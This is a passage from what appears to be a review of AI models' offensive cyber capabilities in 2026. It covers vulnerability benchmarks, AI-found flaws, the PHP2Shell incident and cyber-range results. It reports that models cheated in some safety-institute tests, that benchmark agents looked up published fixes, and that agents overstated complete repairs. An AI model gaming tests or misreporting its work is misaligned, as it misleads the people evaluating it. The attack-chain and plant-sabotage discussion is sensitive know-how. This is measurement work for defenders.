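Much of the paper is about how to mark solutions, and its results cast doubt on other benchmarks. If any crash had counted, Opus 4.6 would have scored 42 on V8 instead of 23, since many of its crashes came from something other than the target flaw. CyberGym's rule, which requires a crash before the fix and none after it, would have rejected 204 of the 464 correct solutions, including more than half of GPT-5.5's on Linux, often because the fixed version still crashed from a closely related bug. Lee and colleagues instead ran each solution on the vulnerable, fixed and newest versions and had a language model judge the logs. Compared with their manual review, the judge wrongly accepted four solutions and rejected 13 correct ones.

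In early runs with internet access, GPT-5.5 solved 122 of the 137 Linux tasks, but some agents had looked up the published fix, and one had downloaded the original trigger. Others succeeded only because they ran with administrator rights, which a real attacker would usually have to gain first. Of 73 GPT-5.5 successes on flaws that an ordinary user can reach, 49 failed without those rights. The table gives results from new runs without internet access and with realistic rights. Even in these runs, a model may know about some of the Linux flaws from training, because they were public by 2023.

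Scores have since risen to 79.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 85.4% for GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI. The company also reports 63.1% for GPT-5.5, about five points more than Lee and colleagues measured, so small differences between companies' figures mean little.

### SWE-Test and the trouble with lists of known flaws

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Test*, cite an analysis in which about 14% of the solutions to an older set of hacking puzzles had leaked to a leading model. They also criticise benchmarks for other reasons. Nobody knows how many flaws a real program contains, so an agent that finds 60% of the flaws on a list has not necessarily found 60% of all the flaws in the program. The agent also gets no credit for finding a genuine flaw that is not on the list. Some benchmarks avoid these problems by planting artificial bugs, but these rarely resemble real ones. A single pass-or-fail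 result also doesn't show where the agent went wrong.

Lists of known flaws are useful even though the total number of flaws is unknown. Researchers can fairly compare two agents that work on the same list, and can measure how often one searcher finds a flaw that another found earlier.

To build SWE-Test, Shi and colleagues ran a fuzzer on 16 real programs until it reached a new branch, a point where the program goes one way or the other depending on its input. They then hid the fuzzer's input and asked agents to construct one that makes the program take the same branch. For instance, a program might reach a certain line only if a font file declares an unusual table length and passes several earlier checks. Each of the 60 tasks has a definite answer that nobody has published.

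The best agent, Qwen3.8-Max in the Claude Code harness, succeeded on 55% of the tasks with a checker that showed how close its attempts had come, and on 50% without it. Seven models averaged 36.4% with the checker and 19.3% without it. Agents usually reached the right function but failed more often at the last step, working out exactly what the input had to contain. The scores with feedback are probably more relevant, since an attacker with a copy of the software can try inputs as often as they like.

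The choice of harness made a large difference. Kimi-K2.6 solved 35% of the tasks in Claude Code, 16.7% in its maker's harness and 3.7% in one called Terminus 2, even though it made more tool calls in Terminus 2 than in its maker's harness. A regulator who tested the model only in Terminus 2 would have concluded that it could hardly do these tasks.

Shi and colleagues call their measure a proxy, since an agent can reach a branch without finding a flaw. In a separate test, agents spent 12 hours on each of 11 programs that a fuzzer had already tested for 72 hours, and found 13 distinct bugs that the researchers confirmed by hand. Qwen3.8-Max found seven of them, while its predecessor Qwen3.7-Max found none. The study included no models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the 55% result does not show the limit of what AI could do.

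### Do only the strongest models matter?

Restricting a model like Mythos Preview makes most sense if publicly available models are much worse at the same work. AISLE, which sells AI-based security analysis, has argued that the gap is small. Its researchers reported in April 2026 that small open-weight models could explain several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, once someone had picked out the relevant code.

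In July, a larger test, *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026), checked whether cheap models could find known flaws again. It used 95 flaws from eight projects, drawn from the hundreds that AISLE's own analyser had found in open-source software. The test's analyser was deliberately simple: a model reads the source files and reports possible flaws, and further rounds of review throw out weak reports. Ten small models each scanned every task four times, with and without a short security briefing that the model wrote for itself. A stronger model then judged the reports and gave credit only if a report matched the original flaw in location, cause, attack condition and effect.

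GPT-5.6 luna found the most flaws, 65 of the 95 (68%) over four scans. The open-weight DeepSeek V4 Flash found up to 62, and GPT-OSS 20B, which costs three cents per million input tokens (fragments of text), found 40. On average, one scan found only about two-thirds of the flaws the same model found in four. Mixing models worked better than repeating one. Twelve scans by three inexpensive models found 70 flaws for $66, while four scans by luna found 65 for $128. All ten models together found 85.

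The main reply is that the analysers were told where to look. Each task named between one and seven files, including the one with the flaw, and the typical task covered 911 lines. But this help may matter less than it seems, because scanning is cheap. Luna's four scans cost about $1.35 per task, so scanning a million lines file by file would cost roughly $1,500. A searcher could therefore scan every file for flaws that are visible within a few files.

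Sorting the results is harder. Even after the automatic review, each model reported three or four findings for every listed flaw it found, or about two per task. At the same rate, a million lines would produce about 2,000 findings, a year's work for someone who spends an hour on each. Files without a known flaw might produce fewer, but models raise plenty of false alarms on sound code. Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues (2026), in *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*, found that six general-purpose models from early 2026 flagged between 15% and 46% of harmless functions as vulnerable. (Their company has a specialised model of its own to promote.)

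The choice of flaws also favours the small models, because an AI analyser had found every one of them and the list therefore leaves out any that such analysers miss. Simecek and colleagues disclose that they all have ties to AISLE, that no human checked the automatic judge, and that they cannot rule out that the models saw the flaws in training. The results also varied greatly by programming language. The median model found 81% of the flaws in JavaScript but only 31% of those in C, the language of OpenSSL, curl and much other shared software whose flaws could affect many organisations at once.

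Google's results partly support AISLE. In a fixed number of runs on the whole V8 engine, Google's lightweight security model found 55 confirmed issues, while the larger Claude Opus 4.6 found 36. But Google had trained its model specifically for the job, and Opus 4.6 was several months old.

Stronger models have a clearer lead in confirming and exploiting flaws than in finding them. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploit development, but that its advantage in discovery was uncertain and lay partly in fewer false alarms, because a model that can build an exploit can check its own findings. Mythos Preview found just one low-severity flaw in curl, which other AI tools had already searched. Anthropic said that, among its newer models, Claude Opus 5 had improved at identifying flaws but remained substantially behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. In SEC-bench Pro, which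 gave no credit for a plausible report without a working trigger, the open-weight models solved under 4% of tasks.

Weaker models also matter for noticing flaws, especially in web applications. In the first half of 2026, turning flaws in browsers and operating systems into attacks depended much more on the strongest models, though later open-weight models may already have reduced that dependence.

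### Attack and repair on nonpublic flaws

The evidence for that comes from an October 2026 study by Heldt and colleagues, which dealt with the exposure problem by using software flaws with no published description or fix. Four of its five test environments involved flaws that the researchers had investigated themselves, including some they had reported privately that were still unpatched. The fifth was a protocol variant they had built. Seven combinations of model and harness tried to attack and repair the same flaws, with up to three hours per task. Fixed scripts gave scores from 0 to 1, with partial credit, and a repair also had to keep the program working.

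| Environment | Average attack score | Average repair score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.333 | 0.500 | Repair |
| B | 0.324 | 0.379 | Repair |
| C | 0.190 | 0.000 | Attack |
| D0 | 0.333 | 0.000 | Attack |
| D1 | 0.603 | 0.083 | Attack |

On average, the agents scored higher on attacks than on repairs, but five environments chosen to match the researchers' own expertise are not enough to show that attack has a general advantage. Attacks and repairs are also scored on different scales, so a 0.3 on one is not equivalent to a 0.3 on the other. The zero scores are more informative. In two environments, the agents made some progress on attacks, but none of the seven combinations earned measurable credit for a repair.

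GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, successors to two of the open-weight models that did badly in SEC-bench Pro, had attack scores of 0.593 and 0.519, close to the 0.600 of Claude Opus 5. Strong attack performance was therefore no longer confined to the best-known American models. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 0.133, but a low attack score does not always mean a lack of skill, since an agent may also decline to submit anything.

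Heldt and colleagues ran a separate comparison on 209 published memory flaws. GPT-5.5 successfully attacked 201 and repaired 178, while Claude Opus 4.7 attacked 167 and repaired 120. GPT-5.3-Codex repaired more flaws than it successfully attacked, 175 compared with 161, though that difference could be due to chance. These rates are far higher than the scores on the nonpublic flaws. Prior exposure to the published flaws may be part of the reason, but the models, tasks and scoring also differed, so the study does not show how much exposure contributed.

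Code that blocks one exploit can still be vulnerable to others. The researchers looked at periods during the defenders' work in which the code did not change and the original exploit had stopped working. In 92 of 524 such periods, or 18%, at least one other exploit still succeeded. This is not a failure rate for finished patches, because some of those periods came before the agent had submitted its repair. But simple repair benchmarks check only whether the original exploit still works, and these results show that this is weak evidence of a complete repair.

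In another experiment, the attacker could read the defender's patch and try again. Attackers won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender had changed the code. That figure overstates their skill, because a patch that broke the program also counted as a win for the attacker, and because the rounds were part of continuing sessions in which one failure could lead to the next. The researchers examined only five rounds in detail. In at least one, a test confirmed that the patch stopped the original exploit, but the attacker then read the patch and got past it.

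Agents also judged their own repairs poorly. In a sample of records from the nonpublic tasks, agents claimed a complete repair in 12, but 9 of those had received less than full marks. Endor Labs, a security company, found a similar gap on 200 real repair tasks, where Claude Fable 5 produced working code in 59.8% of tasks but secure code in only 19.0%. Compagna (2026) reported for the same company that these figures rose to 72.6% and 29% with a different harness.

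Each incomplete repair restarts the patch delay, which for the waterworks could mean waiting months until the next planned shutdown.

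## Field searches: flaws AI has found in software in use

When an AI model reports a flaw in software that people use, the report helps only if the maintainers can confirm the flaw, fix it and get the fix onto users' machines. An AI search for flaws can be judged by how many it reported, how many were real, how serious they were, and how many the maintainers fixed. Few search programmes have published all four figures.

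### Early searches: the AI Cyber Challenge and Big Sleep

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. Teams built systems to find and repair flaws in open-source programs without human help. The organisers planted flaws in real programs so that they could score the results, as in a benchmark, but the systems could also find genuine ones. In the final in August 2025, the systems found 54 planted flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 genuine flaws and produced 11 patches for such flaws.

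Google's agent Big Sleep looked for genuine flaws from the start. In 2024 it found a memory error in SQLite, a small database used in phones, browsers and many other products. The maintainers fixed it the same day, before it reached an official release. In 2025 Google said that Big Sleep had found another SQLite flaw, which attackers already knew about and were preparing to use. That August, Google published a first list of 20 flaws but withheld the details until fixes were ready. *Zero Day Attacks* (Jibunoh, Khanchi and Makanju, 2026) describes Big Sleep as part of a longer line of work at Google, which began with models that sorted bug reports and now includes models that search code and propose repairs for people to review.

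### Searches with restricted models

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, access to Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing. The aim was to let them search their own software for flaws before attackers had a comparable model. The length of this head start depends on how soon open-weight models catch up.

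The best-known find was in FFmpeg, a library that many programs use to play and convert video. Shi and colleagues report that the flaw was sixteen years old and that fuzzers had run the faulty line more than five million times without flagging it. A fuzzer can miss such a flaw because the line causes a crash only when the program is in an unusual state, which the fuzzer's random data may never produce but an agent can work out by reading the code. The flaw's age is good evidence that it was hard to find, but has little to do with how dangerous it was. Anthropic did not rate it as critical, because it would be hard to turn into a working attack.

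Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. Its contractors checked 198 reports by hand and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases, though these reports were a small sample of the total. When Anthropic announced the programme, fewer than 1% of the flaws had been fully fixed, partly because maintainers had had little time. But that same month, Mozilla released a version of Firefox that fixed 271 flaws the model had found.

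OpenAI has a similar programme, Daybreak. Its highest tier, Daybreak Red, is only for approved defenders, who use it to study flaws and check whether an exploit works. Under another OpenAI programme, Patch the Planet, security firms audit open-source projects. PHP, the programming language behind most websites, has used both programmes. PHP's results are described below, but totals for either programme are missing. Google's nearest equivalent from 2026 is a lightweight security model that found 55 confirmed issues in Chrome's JavaScript engine.

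### Windows components without source code

Commercial software usually reaches customers only as machine code, without the names and much of the structure that programmers rely on. Lee, Kim and Zhang (2026), in *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries*, built an agent called SLYP to search Windows machine code for flaws. It translates the code into a readable form, looks for flaws, and writes a small program to crash the suspect component. A debugger, which monitors a program as it runs, checks whether the component crashed.

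The researchers first tested SLYP on 20 Windows objects (parts of system services that other programs can call) containing 64 vulnerable functions in total. SLYP found all 64, OpenAI's Codex found 61 and Claude Code 49, while the best conventional analysis tool found at most 35 and raised many false alarms. The gap was wider in confirming the flaws, where SLYP produced a verified crash in 67.5% of cases and the two commercial agents produced none with their standard tools. Both agents became competitive when given SLYP's tools, so the harness again accounted for much of the difference.

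SLYP has also found 39 zero-days in Windows, 31 in system services and eight in kernel drivers. The researchers reported them all to Microsoft. So far 23 have CVE numbers, and the researchers have earned $203,000 in rewards, or about $5,200 per flaw. The other 16 may be duplicates, too minor for a number or still under review. Flaws in these services mostly help an attacker who already has limited access to a machine and wants full control of it. They are still valuable to criminals, but each is less dangerous by itself than a flaw that lets an outsider in from the internet.

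| Search | Reported | Confirmed | Severity | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Cyber Challenge final, genuine flaws only (2025) | – | 18 | – | 11 patches written |
| Big Sleep, first list (2025) | 20 | – | – | – |
| Mythos Preview at launch (2026) | Thousands | 198 checked by hand | Model's rating exactly right in 89% of those checked | Under 1% |
| Google's lightweight model on Chrome's engine (2026) | – | 55 | – | – |
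| SLYP on Windows (2026) | 39 | 23 with CVE numbers | – | – |

A dash marks a missing figure. The most important gaps are in the column for fixes.

### From a report to an installed fix

When an agent reports a flaw in the unpacking library, a maintainer first has to reproduce it with settings that real users have. She then works out what an attacker could do with it and whether an earlier report covers the same mistake. Somebody writes a fix and checks that it does not break the products that depend on the library. Distributors then build new packages, which each owner has to install. AI has made the report much easier to write, but most of the later steps still need people.

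PHP's security team, a small group of volunteers and paid developers, shows what this does to the workload. Between 1 July and mid-October 2026, the team published 15 CVEs and closed 106 reports that were duplicates, could not be reproduced or did not describe a vulnerability, according to Daubois (2026), in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*. That is about seven rejected reports for every published flaw. Daubois, a member of the team, writes that unchecked output from a model takes as long to rule out as a real bug takes to confirm. If that held for all the reports, the team would have spent seven hours on rejected reports for every hour it spent confirming real ones. (Some of the rejected reports did lead to improvements that make PHP sturdier, so the time was not all wasted.)

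To cope with the reports, the team uses an AI tool, Daybreak Red, which traces reported attacks through PHP's code to check whether they would work and groups reports with the same underlying cause. A person still makes every decision and writes or reviews every patch, and there is a backlog. PHP issues its own CVE numbers, but other projects depend on the code-hosting site GitHub for theirs and face a further delay because GitHub now takes weeks to review some reports.

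Writing the fix can take even longer than confirming the flaw, as PHP's maintainers found in the case that became public a week after Daubois's article.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

By some estimates, more than 70% of websites use PHP. On 21 October, PHP's maintainers released emergency fixes for two related flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that under the right conditions let an attacker run commands on a web server without logging in. Both flaws were in PHP's handling of memory and errors, which nearly every website request involves.

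The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) traces the first signs to 2024. A developer fixing a different problem after an outside audit noticed that PHP could go wrong when it ran out of memory. The security team suspected that an attacker could exploit this but did not know how. Every fix they considered had a serious drawback, such as breaking existing websites or requiring changes to many add-ons maintained by others. The team made decisions by consensus and could not agree on a fix, so work stopped and restarted for months. The Foundation, which pays some of PHP's developers, called the delay a "structural failure".

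Auditors first showed in 2026 that the mistake was dangerous. The Foundation had PHP scanned with Mythos earlier in the year but does not credit that scan with the discovery. On 11 August, a researcher at Calif, a security firm auditing PHP under Patch the Planet, reported an attack that worked unconditionally. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying mistake that day, and the security company Wiz followed on 24 August. According to *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI credited advanced AI with the discovery.

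Three reports of one mistake within two weeks suggest a much higher rediscovery rate than the 2017 studies measured. If rediscovery is almost certain, Rescorla's inequality implies that a flaw is worth reporting whenever secret attacks would do any damage. But this is one case, and the searchers were hardly independent, since they were all auditing the same program that summer. An attacker who used similar tools on PHP in those weeks might well have found the same mistake.

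The fixes took 71 days from Calif's report, although they were the top priority for the Foundation's security staff, who worked nights and weekends. Many people had to know the secret in the meantime, including distributors who needed the patch early to prepare their own packages.

News of the flaws leaked on 20 October, two days before the planned release, when their CVE numbers began to circulate online at about 15:00 UTC. Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* identified one cause, a forum user who had not known about the restrictions. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reported that Calif also published a video of its attack by mistake and that copies kept circulating after the firm deleted it. The Foundation brought the release forward by a day. Early on the 21st, before the official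 release was ready, the software distributor Chainguard published packages that contained the fix, which allowed attackers to study the corrected code while everyone else waited for the release.

Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said that reports of attacks justified the early release. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, replied that the reports did not hold up. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026), a running log of the affair, gives Lorenc some support. It quotes Amazon as saying that one of its decoy servers recorded an attempted attack on 17 October, though Amazon did not know how the attacker had learned of the flaw or whether the attempt would have worked on a real server. Even if attacks had begun, Chainguard's decision protected only its own customers and made everyone else easier to attack.

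Amazon saw the first exploit code at about 02:00 UTC on the 21st, eleven hours after the CVE numbers began to circulate and twelve hours before the official fix. A PHP developer submitted the final changes at 6:30 in the morning after four hours' sleep, according to *The PHP Podcast 2026.10.22* (PHP Architect, 2026). Governments and companies around the world took websites offline that day, and *Black October* (Scribner, 2026) called the situation a cyber emergency.

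Getting the fix installed was a separate problem. VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP. At least 758,000 of them (15%) ran old versions that the PHP project no longer repairs. Cisco's security researchers estimated that about half of all vulnerable systems might never get a patch. In the worked example on patch delay, attackers got hold of 30% of flaws in time to use them if a tenth of machines never received fixes, and 61% if half never did.

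### What attackers did with the flaws

The mass attack that many people feared had not happened by 26 October. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported that a laboratory in Delft had recorded more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 addresses in 70 countries, and that the number was still rising. Most of the addresses, however, had only probed for the flaw. Adel Karimi, who leads threat detection at the AI company Perplexity, had seen attackers gain control of his decoy servers 35 times and could trace each success to the request that caused it. He had deliberately set up the decoys to make the attack easy, so his results show that it could work but not how often it would work on ordinary servers.

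On 23 October, the security company Palo Alto Networks linked a break-in at a European government agency to the PHP flaws. It withdrew the claim two days later because it could not confirm how the attackers had got in.

The security company Dream reported evidence of real victims. Dream Research's *Chained PHP2Shell Exploit Roots 25 Servers, including US Government Servers* (2026) describes an attacker who had taken over firewalls in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. The attacker had narrowed a list of about 19,000 firewalls to 240 targets that matched a custom-built exploit. Dream's vice president of cyber research told Greig (2026), in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*, that 24 of the targets had been compromised, mostly on 23 and 24 October. On 22 of these, the attacker only left a way back in. The other two appeared to belong to an organisation with ties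 to the US government, and the attacker went on to its internal network. Dream found Claude Code and signs of Chinese AI models on the attacker's system, but this does not establish how much of the work AI did. Dream sells its own AI security product, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA declined to comment on the report. Another company, GreyNoise, had seen at least six successful attacks by 29 October.

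The most likely reason for the small number of victims is that the attack was hard to make reliable. According to the computer scientist Steve Bagley, as summarised in Tsai's log, it depended on how a server had arranged its memory, and on a busy website every new visitor changes that arrangement. Attackers therefore had to adapt their method to each kind of target. This protection may not last. The security firm Trail of Bits has built but not released an exploit that its chief executive says works on standard servers under normal load.

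In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the episode had been a real emergency or an overreaction to this and other flaws that AI had found. Few victims are known, but that may be partly because sites were quickly patched or taken offline. Nobody could have known on 21 October that good exploits would be slow to appear. Closing a website for a few hours seems reasonable when the alternative might be losing control of the server. But the early claims of widespread attacks went well beyond the evidence.

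Somebody published details of another PHP flaw two days after the October fixes, and PHP was still preparing the patch on 19 November (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*). Attackers knew about the flaw for nearly four weeks without an official fix being available. Later that day, PHP released patches for seven critical flaws, one of which existed because the October repair had been incomplete (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*).

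### Do defenders gain, or can they not keep up?

OpenAI argues that advanced AI found the PHP flaws before attackers did, and the known dates support this. Auditors had a working attack in August, and the first recorded attempt by an attacker was in October. Without those audits, the problem that developers noticed in 2024 might have stayed unfixed until a criminal worked out how to use it. An earlier study, which Jibunoh and colleagues cite, found that zero-days went undetected for an average of 312 days, so faster searches could save defenders a lot of time. AI searches also seem to be finding the kind of flaw that attackers exploit. Memory errors were behind more of the zero-day attacks that Jibunoh and colleagues reviewed than any other cause, and the flaws in FFmpeg and PHP are both memory errors.

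However, most of the flaws that AI finds would probably never have been used in an attack. Google counted at least 75 zero-days used in attacks in 2024, whereas Mythos Preview alone found thousands of flaws. Rescorla's worry about publishing such flaws therefore still applies, and the study that gave the 312-day average found that attacks became nearly ten times as frequent after disclosure. But attackers had much weaker models in 2024. As their models improve, attackers will find more of the same flaws, so fixing them first will become more useful.

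The argument that defenders are overwhelmed rests on what happens after flaws are found. PHP's maintainers had a backlog before the emergency, took 71 days to make their most urgent repair and then had to correct it. The seven critical flaws in November also suggest that many more remain, although PHP's sudden fame probably attracted more searchers. The Foundation's account ends with an appeal for money, which is a reason for some caution, but the dates and the number of reports support its complaint.

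Both cases hold, but for different software. Big Sleep found the 2024 SQLite error before release, so it did not harm users. Mozilla has paid staff and a browser that updates itself, so it can turn hundreds of reports into fixes that reach most users quickly. Large web hosts can do something similar for their customers, as DreamHost did when it installed the PHP fixes across its whole network. For a project like PHP, which has few experts and millions of installations it does not control, another full-time maintainer would probably help more than another search.

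Defenders benefit least when PHP is built into a device. A website owner can usually update PHP, but a firewall owner has to wait for the manufacturer to release an update, which may never come if the device is too old. John Gallagher of the security company Viakoo warned that attackers could use the method from the firewall campaign to find exposed operational technology. He advised replacing devices that no longer receive updates and taking them off the network, but a waterworks can't do that as quickly as a website owner can install a patch.

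## Simulated attacks on office networks and industrial plants

An exploit usually gives an attacker control of one machine, often not the one they want. Someone who breaks into a waterworks through its website still has to find out what else is on the network, collect passwords and move from machine to machine until they reach the computers that run the pumps. Researchers use cyber ranges to test whether AI agents can do this. These are isolated practice networks with deliberate weaknesses and a final target.

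A range tests whether an agent can link many steps, recover when one goes wrong, and remember for hours which password belongs to which machine. A test on a single flaw hardly measures these abilities. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and an agent has a 95% chance of completing each. If one failure ended the attempt, the agent would finish only 19% of the time. If it noticed each failure and could retry the step once with the same odds, it would finish 92% of the time.

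The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has published the most cyber range results. Before it built ranges, it tested models on capture-the-flag puzzles, which involve breaking into a small system to retrieve hidden text. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explained that these puzzles were too simple and unrealistic for advanced models and largely left out the monitoring that real defenders use.

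### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones is a simulated corporate network with about 20 machines on four subnets (separate sections of the network). The attack has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The agent starts with access to the network, so the simulation does not test whether it could break in from outside.

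Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. It has fewer steps than The Last Ones but has proved harder for models. The range also includes ordinary office systems.

### Results on the two ranges

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. It finished in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps across all ten, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next-best model. The seven unfinished attempts therefore averaged about 18 steps.

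Mythos Preview did not finish Cooling Tower. It got stuck in the office systems, so AISI pointed out that its failure did not necessarily mean it was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten, the first time any model had completed the plant range. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten. Ten attempts are too few for fine comparisons. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, a gap as wide as three against six would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The small sample matters less for Cooling Tower, because even one completion shows that a model can do it.

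By July, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 had also finished the office range. It completed one attempt in ten, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Four closed models, whose weights their makers keep private, had already finished the range.

| Model | Published (2026) | Average steps (of 32) | Complete attacks |
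|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | April | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May | – | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | – | 6 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | July | 11 | – |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | July | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Best closed US models | July | 28.5 | 6 and 7 of 10 |

All these attempts had a limit of 100 million tokens. A dash marks a missing figure.

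On average, Kimi K3 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which came out five months earlier. That fits AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which estimated that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro trailed the best closed models by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. The lag matters because the public versions of the closed models have safeguards, which were switched off for the joint test, while Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

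Some test successes may come from cheating. AISI found that models broke the rules in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs in its cyber tests, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. If models broke the rules at the same rate on the ranges, a score out of ten would change by about one, which is less than the uncertainty from chance.

AISI's list of posts up to 26 October includes no newer scores on either range. The closest evidence for later models is *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* by Irregular, a security company that tested the model with OpenAI in September. Across Irregular's ten multi-stage attack scenarios, Astra succeeded 59% of the time on average, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and solved nine at least once. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 was its strongest model yet on cyber tasks, but the four capability tests in Anthropic's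 *System Card* (2026) covered finding and exploiting flaws, and none was a range.

### How fast the feasible tasks are getting longer

AISI also tracks progress by the length of task a model can complete. It estimates how long a human expert would need for each of its shorter, self-contained cyber tasks, then works out the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes.

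In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised its estimate to 4.7 months. The length would grow about 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did considerably better than either trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether their results were a single jump or the start of a faster trend.

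Other researchers have found similar rates. The research non-profit METR measures a wider range of software tasks, and AISI calculated from METR's results that the length of tasks AI models can complete had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reported that Lyptus Research tested cyber tasks with ten professional experts and estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, compared with 9.8 months for the whole period since 2019. The rough agreement between the three estimates lends them some support, but they all use the same basic method and would share any faults in it.

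The most serious fault is a shortage of long tasks. In May, AISI's set contained only six that would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest was 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the test could no longer measure the limit of the model's ability. AISI had timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and estimated the times for the rest. The February figure does not depend much on any one model, since leaving one out gives a figure between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

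The tasks are also unlike a whole attack. AISI leaves its ranges out of the calculation because it has only two, so the doubling time mostly reflects isolated skills. A model that can solve a six-hour puzzle might still fail on a network where each of six one-hour steps depends on the ones before.

### What a larger computing budget adds

All of AISI's doubling times come from tests that limited models to 2.5 million tokens per task. Until late 2025 such limits made little difference. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* explained that older models soon stopped making progress because they lost track of what they had done, failed to recover from mistakes and planned poorly over long periods. Newer models can make good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger.

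In those tests, the success rate rose by roughly the same amount each time the token budget doubled. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a gain of about five percentage points per doubling. The first few doublings require relatively few extra tokens, but each one requires twice as many as the one before.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises almost in proportion to the time a person would take, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long one. No model had finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped every attempt at 10 million would have concluded that none of these models could take over the network.

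The token budget also affects how fast progress appears. For the best models in July, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the feasible task length from about two hours to about 14. Among models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the higher limit, which shortens the doubling time by more than a third. The 4.7-month figure therefore probably understates the pace for an attacker who can spend more, although it compares old and new models on equal terms. Progress is also uneven, with newer models doing worse than older ones on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set.

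Criminals could easily afford such budgets. AISI put the cost of a 100-million-token attempt on a range at about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The cheapest model was also the weakest of the three, and more attempts don't help if a model always gets stuck at the same step. But an attacker whose model succeeds one time in ten, as Kimi K3 did, would need only 22 attempts for a 90% chance of at least one success, provided the failed attempts go unnoticed, as they do on a range.

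### From a plant's computers to its machinery

Even if an agent gets through a waterworks' office network and can send commands to the pumps, the town may still have water.

To cause physical damage, an attacker must first understand the plant's process. A control screen may show hundreds of readings and settings under abbreviations that only the local engineers use. Stopping a pump for an hour has no noticeable effect if the tank it fills holds a day's supply, and the effect of a change may depend on the time of day. A human attacker might need weeks to work this out. An agent that finds the plant's manuals and drawings could read them much faster, so this is probably the obstacle to physical damage that AI will weaken most.

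Many plants also have safety systems that work separately from the normal controls and shut a process down when pressure, temperature or speed goes beyond a limit. Some are purely mechanical, such as relief valves that open under pressure, so an attacker can't override them through software. But safety systems protect people and machinery better than they keep the service running. An attacker who only triggers an emergency shutdown at a water plant won't cause an explosion, but may leave a town without water until engineers have checked the plant and restarted it.

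Staff can often disconnect the computers and run equipment by hand. How much this helps depends on how many people know how and how long they can keep it up. A waterworks with six employees might manage for a weekend but not for a month. Some industrial processes change too quickly for anyone to control by hand, so the only safe choice is to stop them.

Finally, plants differ, so an attack designed for one may fail at another. Two waterworks in neighbouring towns, for example, may have controllers from different makers, installed twenty years apart and programmed separately. The PHP flaws, by contrast, affected the same software on millions of servers. The variety among plants makes it harder to damage many of them at once and so cause a systemic event. This protection is weaker where many sites use the same controller or remote-access product, and agents could weaken it further by adapting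 an attack to each site with little effort.

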